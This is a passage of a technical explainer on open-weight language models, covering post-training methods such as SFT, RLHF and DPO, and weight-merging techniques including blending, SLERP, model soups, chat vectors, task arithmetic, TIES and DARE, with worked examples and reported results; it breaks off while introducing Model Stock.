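# Model merging and preference tuning of open-weight language models

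## Open weights, fine-tuning and preferences: the background

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and change. Model merging and preference tuning are two ways of changing them. Merging combines the weights of several related models into one set, for instance by averaging them, without further training. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, so that it learns to favour the better kind. Hobbyists, companies and research groups use both methods, often on the same model, and then have to find out whether the result is better than the models they started with.

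### Weights and what publishing them allows

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling procedure picks the next token and appends it, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs at each layer. A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists the families that researchers most often merge, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the models of Mistral and DeepSeek. The sizes range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

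Someone who has a model's weights can run the model privately, study its internals, train it further or do arithmetic on the weights. A company that offers a model only through a website or programming interface keeps most of these abilities to itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, credits open weights with wider access and new research, but notes that a developer cannot recall weights after release and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own data.

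Most developers of open-weight models publish the finished weights but keep the training text private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, goes further with its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the training data, the code and every intermediate checkpoint along with the final models. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a crash, and they can also merge them. Outsiders can search the training data for benchmark questions to find out whether the model was trained on them.

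### From pretrained model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining. The model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on several of the best-known open models, gives an example in his RLHF Book (2026). When Llama 3.1 405B, with pretraining only, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida and then produced scraps of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute trained from a Llama 3.1 model, answered the same prompt with the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

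Everything between those two behaviours is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts with example answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss, the error that training reduces. Fixed markers, which make up the model's chat template, show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and it is small in SFT. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. Small adjustments leave the fine-tuned weights close to those of the base model, the model from which fine-tuning started. Song and Zheng regard this closeness to a shared start as the main reason merging works.

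SFT trains a model to imitate examples, which limits what it can learn. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its small model SmolLM3, gives the example of a model that cannot fix its own buggy code. If the training examples contain no good fixes, SFT doesn't show the model what a better answer would look like. Preference tuning does this by comparing answers. Each training item is a prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

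OpenAI established the standard recipe in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers fine-tuned a model on roughly 10,000 example answers. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), worked, but it needed several models running together, and groups outside the large companies had trouble reproducing it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the model directly on pairs of answers labelled by preference and needs no separate reward model. According to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course, it took people until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work, and open preference tuning grew rapidly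 after that.

Many recipes now end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, with SFT, DPO and then this kind of reinforcement learning, and saw gains at each stage. This order is conventional, but not all developers follow it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a first round of SFT, a long run of reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples and then more reinforcement learning that also used preference rewards.

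Researchers disagree about how much post-training can add. In 2023, the paper *LIMA* proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. Lambert thinks this is wrong as a general claim, because reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can teach a pretrained model to write out long chains of reasoning, after which it scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. He still holds that the base model determines most of what a final model can become. His example is OLMoE, a small Allen Institute model whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 when the team redid the post-training and left the pretraining largely unchanged. That gain could reflect new ability or better use of existing ability. A more informative experiment comes from Hugging Face, which first trained SmolLM3's pretrained model on a large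 body of worked reasoning and then applied the same SFT data as before. In the mode where the model reasons at length, scores on a mathematics competition and a coding benchmark nearly tripled. So the choice of starting model probably matters more than any refinement of the tuning, and a light round of preference tuning is a poor way to teach a skill that the starting model lacks.

### Log-probability and KL divergence

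Preference tuning needs a number for how likely a model is to give a particular answer. A model assigns a probability to each token in turn, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. Products of hundreds of small numbers soon become too small for a computer to represent, so programs add logarithms instead:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

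Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second, and so on. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36 and the log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02. No term can be above zero, so each added token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. A long answer therefore tends to have a much lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

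Comparing the log-probabilities that two models give to the same answers shows how far apart the models are. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two models p and q and a given prompt, with the sum running over all possible answers y, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)]

Suppose only two answers are possible. The original model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after tuning the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the tuned model from the original is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If tuning had changed nothing, the divergence would be zero. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

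Real models have far too many possible answers to sum over, so the usual method, as Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs*, is to sample answers from the tuned model, compute each answer's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. The estimate is noisy and can even be negative on a small sample. In RLHF, the training objective is the reward minus a multiple of this divergence from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model before tuning. The penalty keeps the model from producing odd text that happens to score well. People also monitor the divergence during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*. A small value is weaker evidence because it is an average over the sampled prompts, and a model can stay close to its reference on those while behaving quite differently on others.

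### The Bradley–Terry model

Preference data consist of verdicts: this answer beat that one. To train on them, or to rank anything by them, one needs a rule that connects verdicts with scores. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets A's chance of beating B equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the strengths are written as exponentials, e to the power s_A and e to the power s_B, the rule becomes

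P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The scores s are usually also called strengths. If A has a strength of 1.0 and its opponent 0.4, the difference is 0.6 and A wins with a probability of about 0.65. Strengths of 11.0 and 10.4 give the same result because the formula uses only the difference, so a strength is meaningful only relative to the others.

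Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Each verdict contributes a loss of −log σ(winner's strength − loser's strength). At the strengths above, the loss is 0.44 if A wins and 1.04 if B wins, so the less likely result changes the estimates more. In preference tuning, the competitors are two answers to one prompt. When models are rated, the competitors are the models, and people or other models decide each winner by comparing their answers.

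The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 65 per cent of the time and B beats C 65 per cent of the time, A should beat C about 77 per cent of the time. This is convenient, but the model's main weakness is that it rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Real preferences can run in such cycles. They also shift with context and mix several qualities that one number cannot separate, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out. Lambert nevertheless regards the formula as a useful approximation that often works well for training. That does not mean it works equally well for ranking models, because a rating has to reduce a model's performance on every sort of prompt to one strength.

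### Why people merge and tune open models

The main attraction of starting from open weights is the lower cost. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or some $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. About 47 of those days went into pretraining and its later phases, which anyone who starts from published weights can skip. Merging is even cheaper. Arcee's *mergekit*, the usual tool for it, runs on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the merged model needs no more compute to run than one of the original models. Merging also needs no training data, which is useful because people who fine-tune models often don't publish theirs. Preference tuning does need data, but typically far less than SFT, and other models can generate the preference pairs.

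Three open-source tools cover most of the work of merging, tuning and testing models. Mergekit reads a short configuration file that names the models and the method, then writes out the merged weights. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports that people have merged thousands of models with it. TRL, which Hugging Face maintains, handles SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, runs a model through standard benchmarks under fixed conditions and records the scores. Hugging Face advises users to ask first whether an existing model already does the job and whether they have a way to measure success.

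A typical project blends or merges models first, then tunes the result, checks it and judges it. Blending means averaging the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model. Merging in the wider sense combines several fine-tuned models, often using their task vectors, which are the differences between their weights and the base model's. The Olmo team followed roughly this order for the 32-billion-parameter model. They ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel, spent about twelve hours evaluating and merging, and then ran DPO on the result.

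A new model should be checked for obvious faults before it is compared with others, because benchmark scores can look good even when something is plainly wrong. When Hugging Face's team asked an early version of SmolLM3 to play a character, such as a pirate, it ignored the request. A bug had stripped the system message, the text that sets the model's role, from every training example. The bug had not shown up in the benchmark scores, which did not change when the team fixed it. After these checks, the model can be compared with the models it was made from and with its rivals, using either an average of benchmark scores or a rating computed from pairwise comparisons. The tests should be ready before work on the model begins. The SmolLM3 team started training before many of its tests existed and later called that a mistake.

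## Blending a base model with its fine-tuned version

Blending a fine-tuned model with its base is the simplest kind of merge. People do it mostly to recover skills that fine-tuning has damaged, or to get behaviour between that of the two models.

### Why averaging weights can work

It isn't obvious that blending should work. A network's output does not change in proportion to its weights, so averaging two good sets of weights could easily produce a useless network, and for most pairs of networks it does.

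In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when two trained networks can be blended without increasing error. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, showing each copy the training images in a different order. They then tested 30 evenly spaced blends along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two trained copies. If the barrier is close to zero (they allowed up to 2 per cent), the networks are called linearly mode connected. A "mode" is a set of weights with low loss.

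When the copies separated at the random starting weights, the blends in the middle did no better than guessing, except in a very small network for reading digits. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared some training before separating. This took 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50.

Models fine-tuned from the same base share all of their pretraining. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned one pretrained image model twice and found no barrier between the two resulting models. Some blends of the two even did slightly better than either model alone. Networks trained on the same tasks from random weights had clear barriers between them, and their weights were much further apart. On one set of photographs, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 193,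 against 815 for two networks trained from scratch.

A standard bound, which Song and Zheng give in their survey, shows why distance matters:

loss(average) − mean loss of the two models ≤ (L / 8) · ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

Here ‖W₁ − W₂‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, and L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. Halving the distance cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. The bound helps explain the general pattern, but it can't predict whether a particular blend will work because L is hard to estimate for a large model.

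Models that were pretrained separately are also hard to average because the neurons in a layer have no natural order, which *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) treats as a primary obstacle. Suppose a tiny network has two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 receives input x and has an output weight of 3, and neuron 2 receives input y and has an output weight of 1, so the network computes 3x + y. A second network computes the same function with its neurons in the opposite order. If we average the two, both neurons receive half of x and half of y, and both have an output weight of 2. The merged network therefore computes 2x + 2y, even though both original networks computed 3x + y.

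A layer with d neurons has d! possible orders, so two separate training runs will almost never produce the same one. Fine-tuning largely keeps the order from pretraining. Methods such as Git Re-Basin reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging, but some of the increase in loss caused by averaging can remain. Picking two models that share a base is much easier because so many related open-weight models are available.

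### Checks before blending

The first step in blending a base model with its fine-tuned version is to confirm that one was trained from the other. A model's download page usually names the model it came from. Matching size and architecture are weak evidence, because two 7-billion-parameter models from separate pretraining runs can have matrices of identical shape, and software can average them without reporting an error.

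If the ancestry is in doubt, one can calculate the relative distance between the two models, which is the length of the difference between their weights divided by the length of one model's weights. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) calculated distances of about 0.55 and 0.64 per cent in *The Thinking Spectrum* for two pairs of models that others had merged successfully. Two unrelated sets of weights of similar overall size would be nearly perpendicular, which gives a relative distance of about 140 per cent. A distance near that is a good reason not to merge the models.

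The two models must have the same number of layers, the same layer widths and the same arrangement of attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. A model's configuration file lists these. The tokenizers, which split text into numbered tokens, must match too, because each row of a model's embedding table stores the vector for one token. If token 5,000 is "river" in one model and "tax" in the other, the blend gets a vector halfway between the two. People who fine-tune models sometimes add tokens, which makes one table longer than the other, and whoever blends the models must decide what to do with the extra rows.

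A chat template mismatch is easy to overlook because it causes no error during the merge. If the two models learned different end-of-turn markers, the blend may produce neither reliably and keep writing after the answer is complete. A pretrained model has usually not learned a chat template, so blending it with a tuned model calls for the tuned model's template.

### The formula and what α changes

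The formula for each weight is

W = (1 − α)·W_base + α·W_tuned

where α is the merge coefficient. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.50 in the tuned one. With α = 0.9, the new weight is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.47. With α = 1.3, it is −0.3 × 0.20 + 1.3 × 0.50 = 0.59, which lies beyond the tuned value. Values of α between 0 and 1 interpolate between the models, and values above 1 extrapolate past the tuned one. One can also write the formula as W_base + α·(W_tuned − W_base), the base weights plus α times the task vector.

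Lowering α undoes part of the fine-tuning, and whether that helps depends on what the base model could do. If the base is a general assistant and the tuned model a specialist, a lower α tends to restore general abilities and weaken the specialist ones somewhat. Crisostomi mentions language models that became worse at following instructions after training on animal sounds or robotics, then recovered when their developers blended the earlier weights back in. Hugging Face used a blend to restore SmolLM3's handling of long documents. If the base is only pretrained, a low α removes the assistant behaviour, so the blend may ramble, ignore the question or fail to stop.

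### Choosing α on held-out tests

No formula gives the best α in advance, so people sweep it, building blends at several values and testing each one. Steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1 are a sensible start. A sweep needs no training, and nearly all the work is running the tests. The blends at α = 0 and α = 1 should reproduce the scores of the original models. If they don't, the merging or testing code has a bug, and the scores in between can't be trusted.

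The tests should cover the skill that fine-tuning was meant to add, the skills it may have damaged, and formatting, such as whether answers end properly. It is best to choose α on one set of questions and report the result on another, because the highest of eleven noisy scores is partly luck and will usually be lower on new questions. The noise can be large. AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, has 30 problems a year across two papers, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on a year's set. It helps to run each value several times and to use finer steps where the score changes quickly. An α in the middle of a broad range of good scores is safer than one at an isolated peak.

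### SLERP

Averaging two vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, avoids this by moving along an arc instead of a straight line:

SLERP(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω]·W₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω]·W₂

Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors, and t has the same role as α. For the perpendicular unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the linear midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. To find the midpoint, SLERP multiplies each vector by sin 45° / sin 90°, or 0.71, and the sum, (0.71, 0.71), has a length of 1.

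For closely related models with the same base, SLERP is nearly identical to linear interpolation because the angle between the models is small. The most distant pair that Lan and colleagues measured had a relative distance of 7.9 per cent, which means an angle of at most 4.5 degrees. At that angle, SLERP multiplies each model by 0.5004 at the midpoint instead of 0.5, so the linear midpoint is 0.08 per cent shorter. At a more typical distance of 0.6 per cent, the difference is less than a thousandth of a per cent. SLERP could still matter for some matrices, because merging tools usually treat each matrix separately and individual matrices can differ by more than the whole model does.

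Experiments give mixed evidence on whether SLERP is better than linear averaging. Lan and colleagues compared seven established merging methods, including these two, and found none that was consistently ahead. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately with the mathematics and coding versions of the model, and SLERP did best of five methods. Most of the merges still scored between their two parent models, and on hard mathematics problems they scored below both. Sigrist and Waldis suggest that SLERP respects the geometry of the weights better, but this hypothesis can explain little when the models are closely related, because the angles between their weights are small. It is sensible to sweep α with linear averaging before trying SLERP.

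### Interpolation and extrapolation from 2021 to 2024

The method became popular through work on images. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, can sort pictures into categories without fine-tuning for the task. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy there but lowered it on sketches, sculptures and other unusual pictures of the same things. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the last column averaged over five sets of unusual pictures.

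| Model | ImageNet | Unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Blend, best α for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 |

The blend at α = 0.5 beat both the original model and the tuned model on both measures. The last row slightly overstates the benefit of blending because Wortsman and colleagues chose α using the same scores it reports, but the gain over 0.5 is small anyway. They partly explain the result with a simpler case in which they tuned only the final layer, so averaging the weights was the same as averaging the outputs. The original model was more confident on the unusual pictures and the tuned model on ordinary photographs, so the average tended to follow whichever model was better suited to the picture.

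The WiSE-FT paper recommended α = 0.5 when there is no better information, but a mid-range α doesn't always work well. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combined WiSE-FT with a different way of fine-tuning CLIP and found that a mid-range α was no longer close to the best. The later paper suggests that this kind of fine-tuning may have moved the weights out of the low-loss region they shared with the original model.

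A model soup applies the same idea to several fine-tuned versions of one model. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best result and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the models' weights instead. Of 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the best scored 80.38 per cent on ImageNet, and the plain average of all 72 scored 79.97. A greedy soup did better, at 81.03 per cent. To make it, they sorted the models by accuracy on held-out images, started with the best, and added each of the others in turn only if the averaged model's accuracy on those images did not fall. On the unusual pictures, the greedy soup scored 50.75 per cent, against 47.83 for the best single model. Running all 72 models and combining their outputs gave a slightly higher ImageNet score, 81.19, but took 72 times the computation for every picture.

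The chat vector brought weight arithmetic to the problem of adding a language to an assistant. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the weights of Meta's pretrained LLaMA 2 from those of its chat version. The difference is the task vector for everything that Meta's supervised fine-tuning and preference training had changed. They then added it to a copy of LLaMA 2 that had been through further pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text:

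W_new = W_Chinese + (W_chat − W_base)

GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 80 questions from 0 to 10. The Chinese model with the chat vector got 7.03. The usual approach, fine-tuning the Chinese model on about 80,000 examples, got 6.13, and doing both got 7.37. The vector has to come from the same model family as the target, so for Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral-7B, it came from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model.

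Huang and colleagues also tested another model, Chinese-LLaMA, where using half the vector instead of all of it lowered the score from 7.07 to 4.61. On a version that already had instruction tuning in Chinese, half the vector did as well as all of it (7.89 against 7.86), and that version scored 7.58 with no vector. So a low coefficient lowered the score only where the vector was the model's sole source of assistant behaviour. The drop of about two and a half points is large, but eighty questions and a single AI judge are too little to settle the smaller differences.

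ExPO, the method in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), takes a checkpoint from before preference tuning and one from after, and follows the line from the first to the second past the tuned model. In the paper, α is measured from the tuned model, so its 0.3 corresponds to 1.3 in the formula above. The paper treats α like a sampling setting, adjusted by generating answers and scoring them, and says a 7-billion-parameter model needs one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It reports that ExPO improves ready-made models of various sizes.

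Extrapolation makes sense if preference tuning moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early. It will also exaggerate whatever else the tuning did, such as making answers longer. Evidence for linear mode connectivity gives little assurance that extrapolation will work, because it concerns the line between two models. Neyshabur and colleagues define a low-loss region partly by the rise in loss when one extrapolates out of it. Small steps past α = 1 are worth including in a sweep when the score is still rising at that point.

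### Tests on recent language models

Reasoning models created a new use for blending. Alibaba publishes some Qwen3 models in two versions, an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that first writes a long chain of reasoning. The Thinking version is better at hard problems but takes much more compute to run. A blend of the two might keep most of the accuracy while using less compute. The same formula works with Instruct in place of the base, even though neither version is the base of the other.

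Lan and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion and a 30-billion-parameter pair. They found no collapse at any blend, even though the relative distances, 7.9 and 3.8 per cent, were many times those of ordinary merges. Accuracy on competition mathematics and answer length both changed slowly at first, then rose steeply when the Thinking model's share was between about 0.6 and 0.7. Some blends were more accurate than the Thinking model and used fewer tokens, at α = 0.8 for the smaller pair and 0.7 for the larger.

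They then varied α in steps of 0.01 over the range where scores rose steeply, with 20 runs at each value. On the larger pair of models, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025, it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three competitions, scores improved significantly only from about 0.69. The default of 0.5 from the image work would have been too low to get these gains on any of the three. An α chosen on easy problems may be too low for hard ones.

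Lan and colleagues think a blend behaves like a checkpoint from partway through training a direct model into a thinking one. If the last part of that training mainly made answers longer, this would explain why a blend can beat the Thinking model. But Alibaba did not train the Thinking models that way, and Lan and colleagues say they have no mathematical basis for the idea, so for now it is just a useful analogy.

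*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that the loss of any blend of an Instruct and a Thinking model is at most slightly above that of the worse parent. It infers linear mode connectivity from the models' shared ancestry, then derives the bound from that connectivity. Shared ancestry makes connectivity likely but does not guarantee it, especially after long training, so the sweeps are better evidence than this proof that the blends are safe.

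*OckBench* (2025), a benchmark that counts tokens as well as correct answers, includes a blend of the same 4-billion-parameter pair. The Thinking model averaged 27,238 tokens per answer and got 22.0 per cent of the questions right. Blending cut redundant reasoning. The blend gave its most stable results with the Thinking model's sampling settings, so a sweep that uses the wrong settings could underrate a good blend.

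Papers from mid-2026 use interpolation as one part of a larger method. *GRIP* (2026) gives each module its own α and learns these values from a reward signal while both parent models stay frozen. It reports a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than earlier merging schemes, but it requires training, which ordinary blending avoids. *ThinkSwitch* (2026) uses interpolation to transfer training on a narrow new task to a thinking checkpoint. It works only for model families released in compatible instruct and thinking versions.

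Blending is also still a way to add a language with little compute. Lertpiya, Khamnuansin and colleagues (2026), in *THaLLE-ThaiLLM*, averaged Qwen3-8B in equal parts with ThaiLLM-8B, which comes from the same base and had further pretraining on 63 billion tokens of Thai. With reasoning switched off, the blend scored 0.707 on the Thai national exam for ninth grade, against 0.660 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.623 against 0.545 on the twelfth-grade exam. On a 25-question investment adviser's exam, it scored 0.72 against 0.64, a gain of only two correct answers. The team tried only one ratio and did not report exam scores for ThaiLLM-8B alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from blending and how much from the Thai pretraining.

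An equal blend keeps half of Qwen's assistant training and half of the Thai pretraining, whereas the chat-vector recipe adds both in full. Half was evidently enough for exam questions. Given how Chinese-LLaMA responded to half a chat vector, it would be worth testing an equal blend on open-ended conversation before relying on it.

### How a failed blend shows

The quickest check is to read a few dozen answers. Endless repetition or incoherent text at every α between the two ends usually indicates a basic mismatch, such as different tokenizers or a wrong ancestor. This check works best with the repetition penalty off, because that sampling setting makes tokens less likely once they have appeared and can hide the repetition. Huang and colleagues set the penalty to 1.15 for their Mistral-based models, so their results provide little evidence about whether the models would have repeated themselves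 without it.

A broken format is more common and less serious. The blend may answer correctly but omit the end-of-turn marker or mix the styles of its two parents. Lan and colleagues found stray reasoning tags in some of their blends. Creative writing scores also fell at some values of α. After looking at the texts, they attributed this mainly to inconsistent formatting, since human readers did not find the writing itself worse. A benchmark that extracts answers automatically can mark such output as wrong, so one should read the failed outputs before concluding that the blend has lost a skill.

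A dip in the middle of the sweep indicates a real barrier. Suppose the base model scores 60 on a test and the tuned model scores 70. A blend that scores 64 is an ordinary compromise, but one that scores 45 is worse than both models and suggests that the line between them crosses a region of high loss. Loss on held-out text is a useful second measurement because it changes smoothly and depends less on formatting. A steep rise like the one between 0.6 and 0.7 in the Qwen3 blends is not a dip, because the scores there never collapsed.

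If a dip remains after the tokenizers, templates and ancestry have been ruled out as causes, the tuned model has probably moved too far from its base. Values of α close to 0 or 1 may still work. Otherwise, the remedy is to fine-tune again more gently. In the model soup experiments, averaging weights did worse relative to averaging outputs when the learning rate was high, and moderate learning rates gave the best soups.

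## Merging several fine-tuned models

Many people want to combine several models fine-tuned from the same base, such as models for mathematics, coding and Italian. Averaging their weights is the obvious approach, but it keeps only a fraction of what each model learned, and important changes in one model can cancel important changes in another. Most merging methods published since 2022 are attempts to reduce this loss.

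### Task vectors and task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that people can add, subtract and scale task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and base weights, to change what a model does. To merge n models, one adds their task vectors to the base:

W = W_base + λ · (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Here τ₁ is the task vector of model 1, and λ is a merge coefficient that scales the whole update. With a single model, this is the blending formula with λ in place of α.

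In a toy model with four weights, training on mathematics changed the weights by (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.02), and training on code changed them by (−0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.01). The sum of these two task vectors is (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.03), and their average is (0.1, 0.15, 0.4, 0.015). The changes to the first weight were large but in opposite directions, so they mostly cancel in the merged model. Both changes to the third weight were increases, so the sum keeps them in full.

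Ilharco's team tried this with eight versions of the image model CLIP, each fine-tuned for one task, such as recognising cars, satellite pictures or handwritten digits. Merging two of them kept 98.9 per cent of the separate fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2 per cent. The team also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

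Adding vectors from models that other people had fine-tuned improved scores much less. For four text classification tasks, Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face for the best one to add to their own fine-tuned model. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" suggested that adding task vectors works because they are nearly perpendicular. This is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Vectors for different tasks mostly had cosines close to zero, so adding one should barely disturb the others, but this explanation turned out to be incomplete.

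### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two ways in which task vectors interfere. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly without much effect on performance, and when one averages models, these negligible changes dilute a large change that another model needs. Changes with opposite signs also cancel, as in the first weight of the toy model. TIES deals with both problems in three steps:

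1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest values, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect signs. For each weight, add up the trimmed values. The sign of the total becomes the sign for that weight.
3. Merge. For each weight, average only the values that have the elected sign, leaving out zeros.

If we keep the larger half of each toy vector, the mathematics vector becomes (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0) and the coding vector becomes (−0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The totals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0, so every elected sign is positive, and TIES discards the −0.6. The result is (0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0). The first weight now gets the full change from the mathematics specialist, but the coding specialist loses its largest change.

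Papers differ on the averaging step. Yadav's team divided by the number of models that agree with the elected sign, and *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives the same formula. A 2026 study by Hitit and colleagues, described below, gives a formula that divides by the total number of models, which would turn the toy result into (0.4, 0.2, 0.25, 0). Dividing by the total reduces changes that only one model made relative to changes that the models share, so adjusting λ can't undo the difference. If both specialists had kept a change of 0.4 to some weight, for example, the two rules would give the same value there.

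The evidence for trimming is good. Across eleven tasks, keeping the top 20 per cent of each task vector performed about as well as keeping everything. The merged models still scored well short of the separate fine-tuned models. On language tasks with Google's T5-Large, TIES averaged 76.9 and task arithmetic 73.3, compared with 88.8 for the separate models and 88.1 for one model trained on all the tasks together.

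### DARE

TIES drops the smallest changes, whereas DARE drops changes at random. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu and colleagues (2023) set each number in a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplied the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size.

This sounds destructive, but a layer's output is a sum over thousands of weights. If fine-tuning changed a weight by δ and the input to that weight is x, the change contributes δx to the sum. After DARE, its expected contribution is

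(1 − p) · [1 / (1 − p)] · δx = δx

so the layer's expected output stays the same. Any single draw will be off, and the variance of each term is δ²x² · p/(1 − p), which is 9 times δ²x² at p = 0.9 and 99 times at p = 0.99. The errors average out only if the changes are many and small.

The experiments fit this. SFT usually changed weights by less than 0.002, and Yu's team could drop 90 per cent of the changes, or 99 per cent in the largest models, with little effect. Without the rescaling, dropping 30 or 40 per cent made results noticeably worse. After continued pretraining, changes reached about 0.03 and DARE no longer worked. DARE is therefore a poor choice for a model that has had long further training in a new language.

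Yu and colleagues hoped that sparse task vectors would interfere less. At p = 0.9, two models both keep their change to a given weight only 1 per cent of the time. But the expected sum is the same as in plain task arithmetic, so DARE can't remove conflicts on average. It could still help before a step like TIES's sign election. *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared TIES with and without DARE on pairs of Llama 3.1 8B specialists. The mean score was 50.0 with DARE and 49.9 without it for SFT specialists, and 67.1 either way for specialists trained by reinforcement learning.

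### Model Stock

Model soups can need dozens of fine-tuned models, and Jang, Yun and Han (2024) developed *Model Stock* to reduce that number. They fine-tuned CLIP 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The individual models scored 79.72 per cent on average, and a model made by averaging the weights of all 50 scored 80.59 per cent. They wanted to estimate those averaged weights from only two models.

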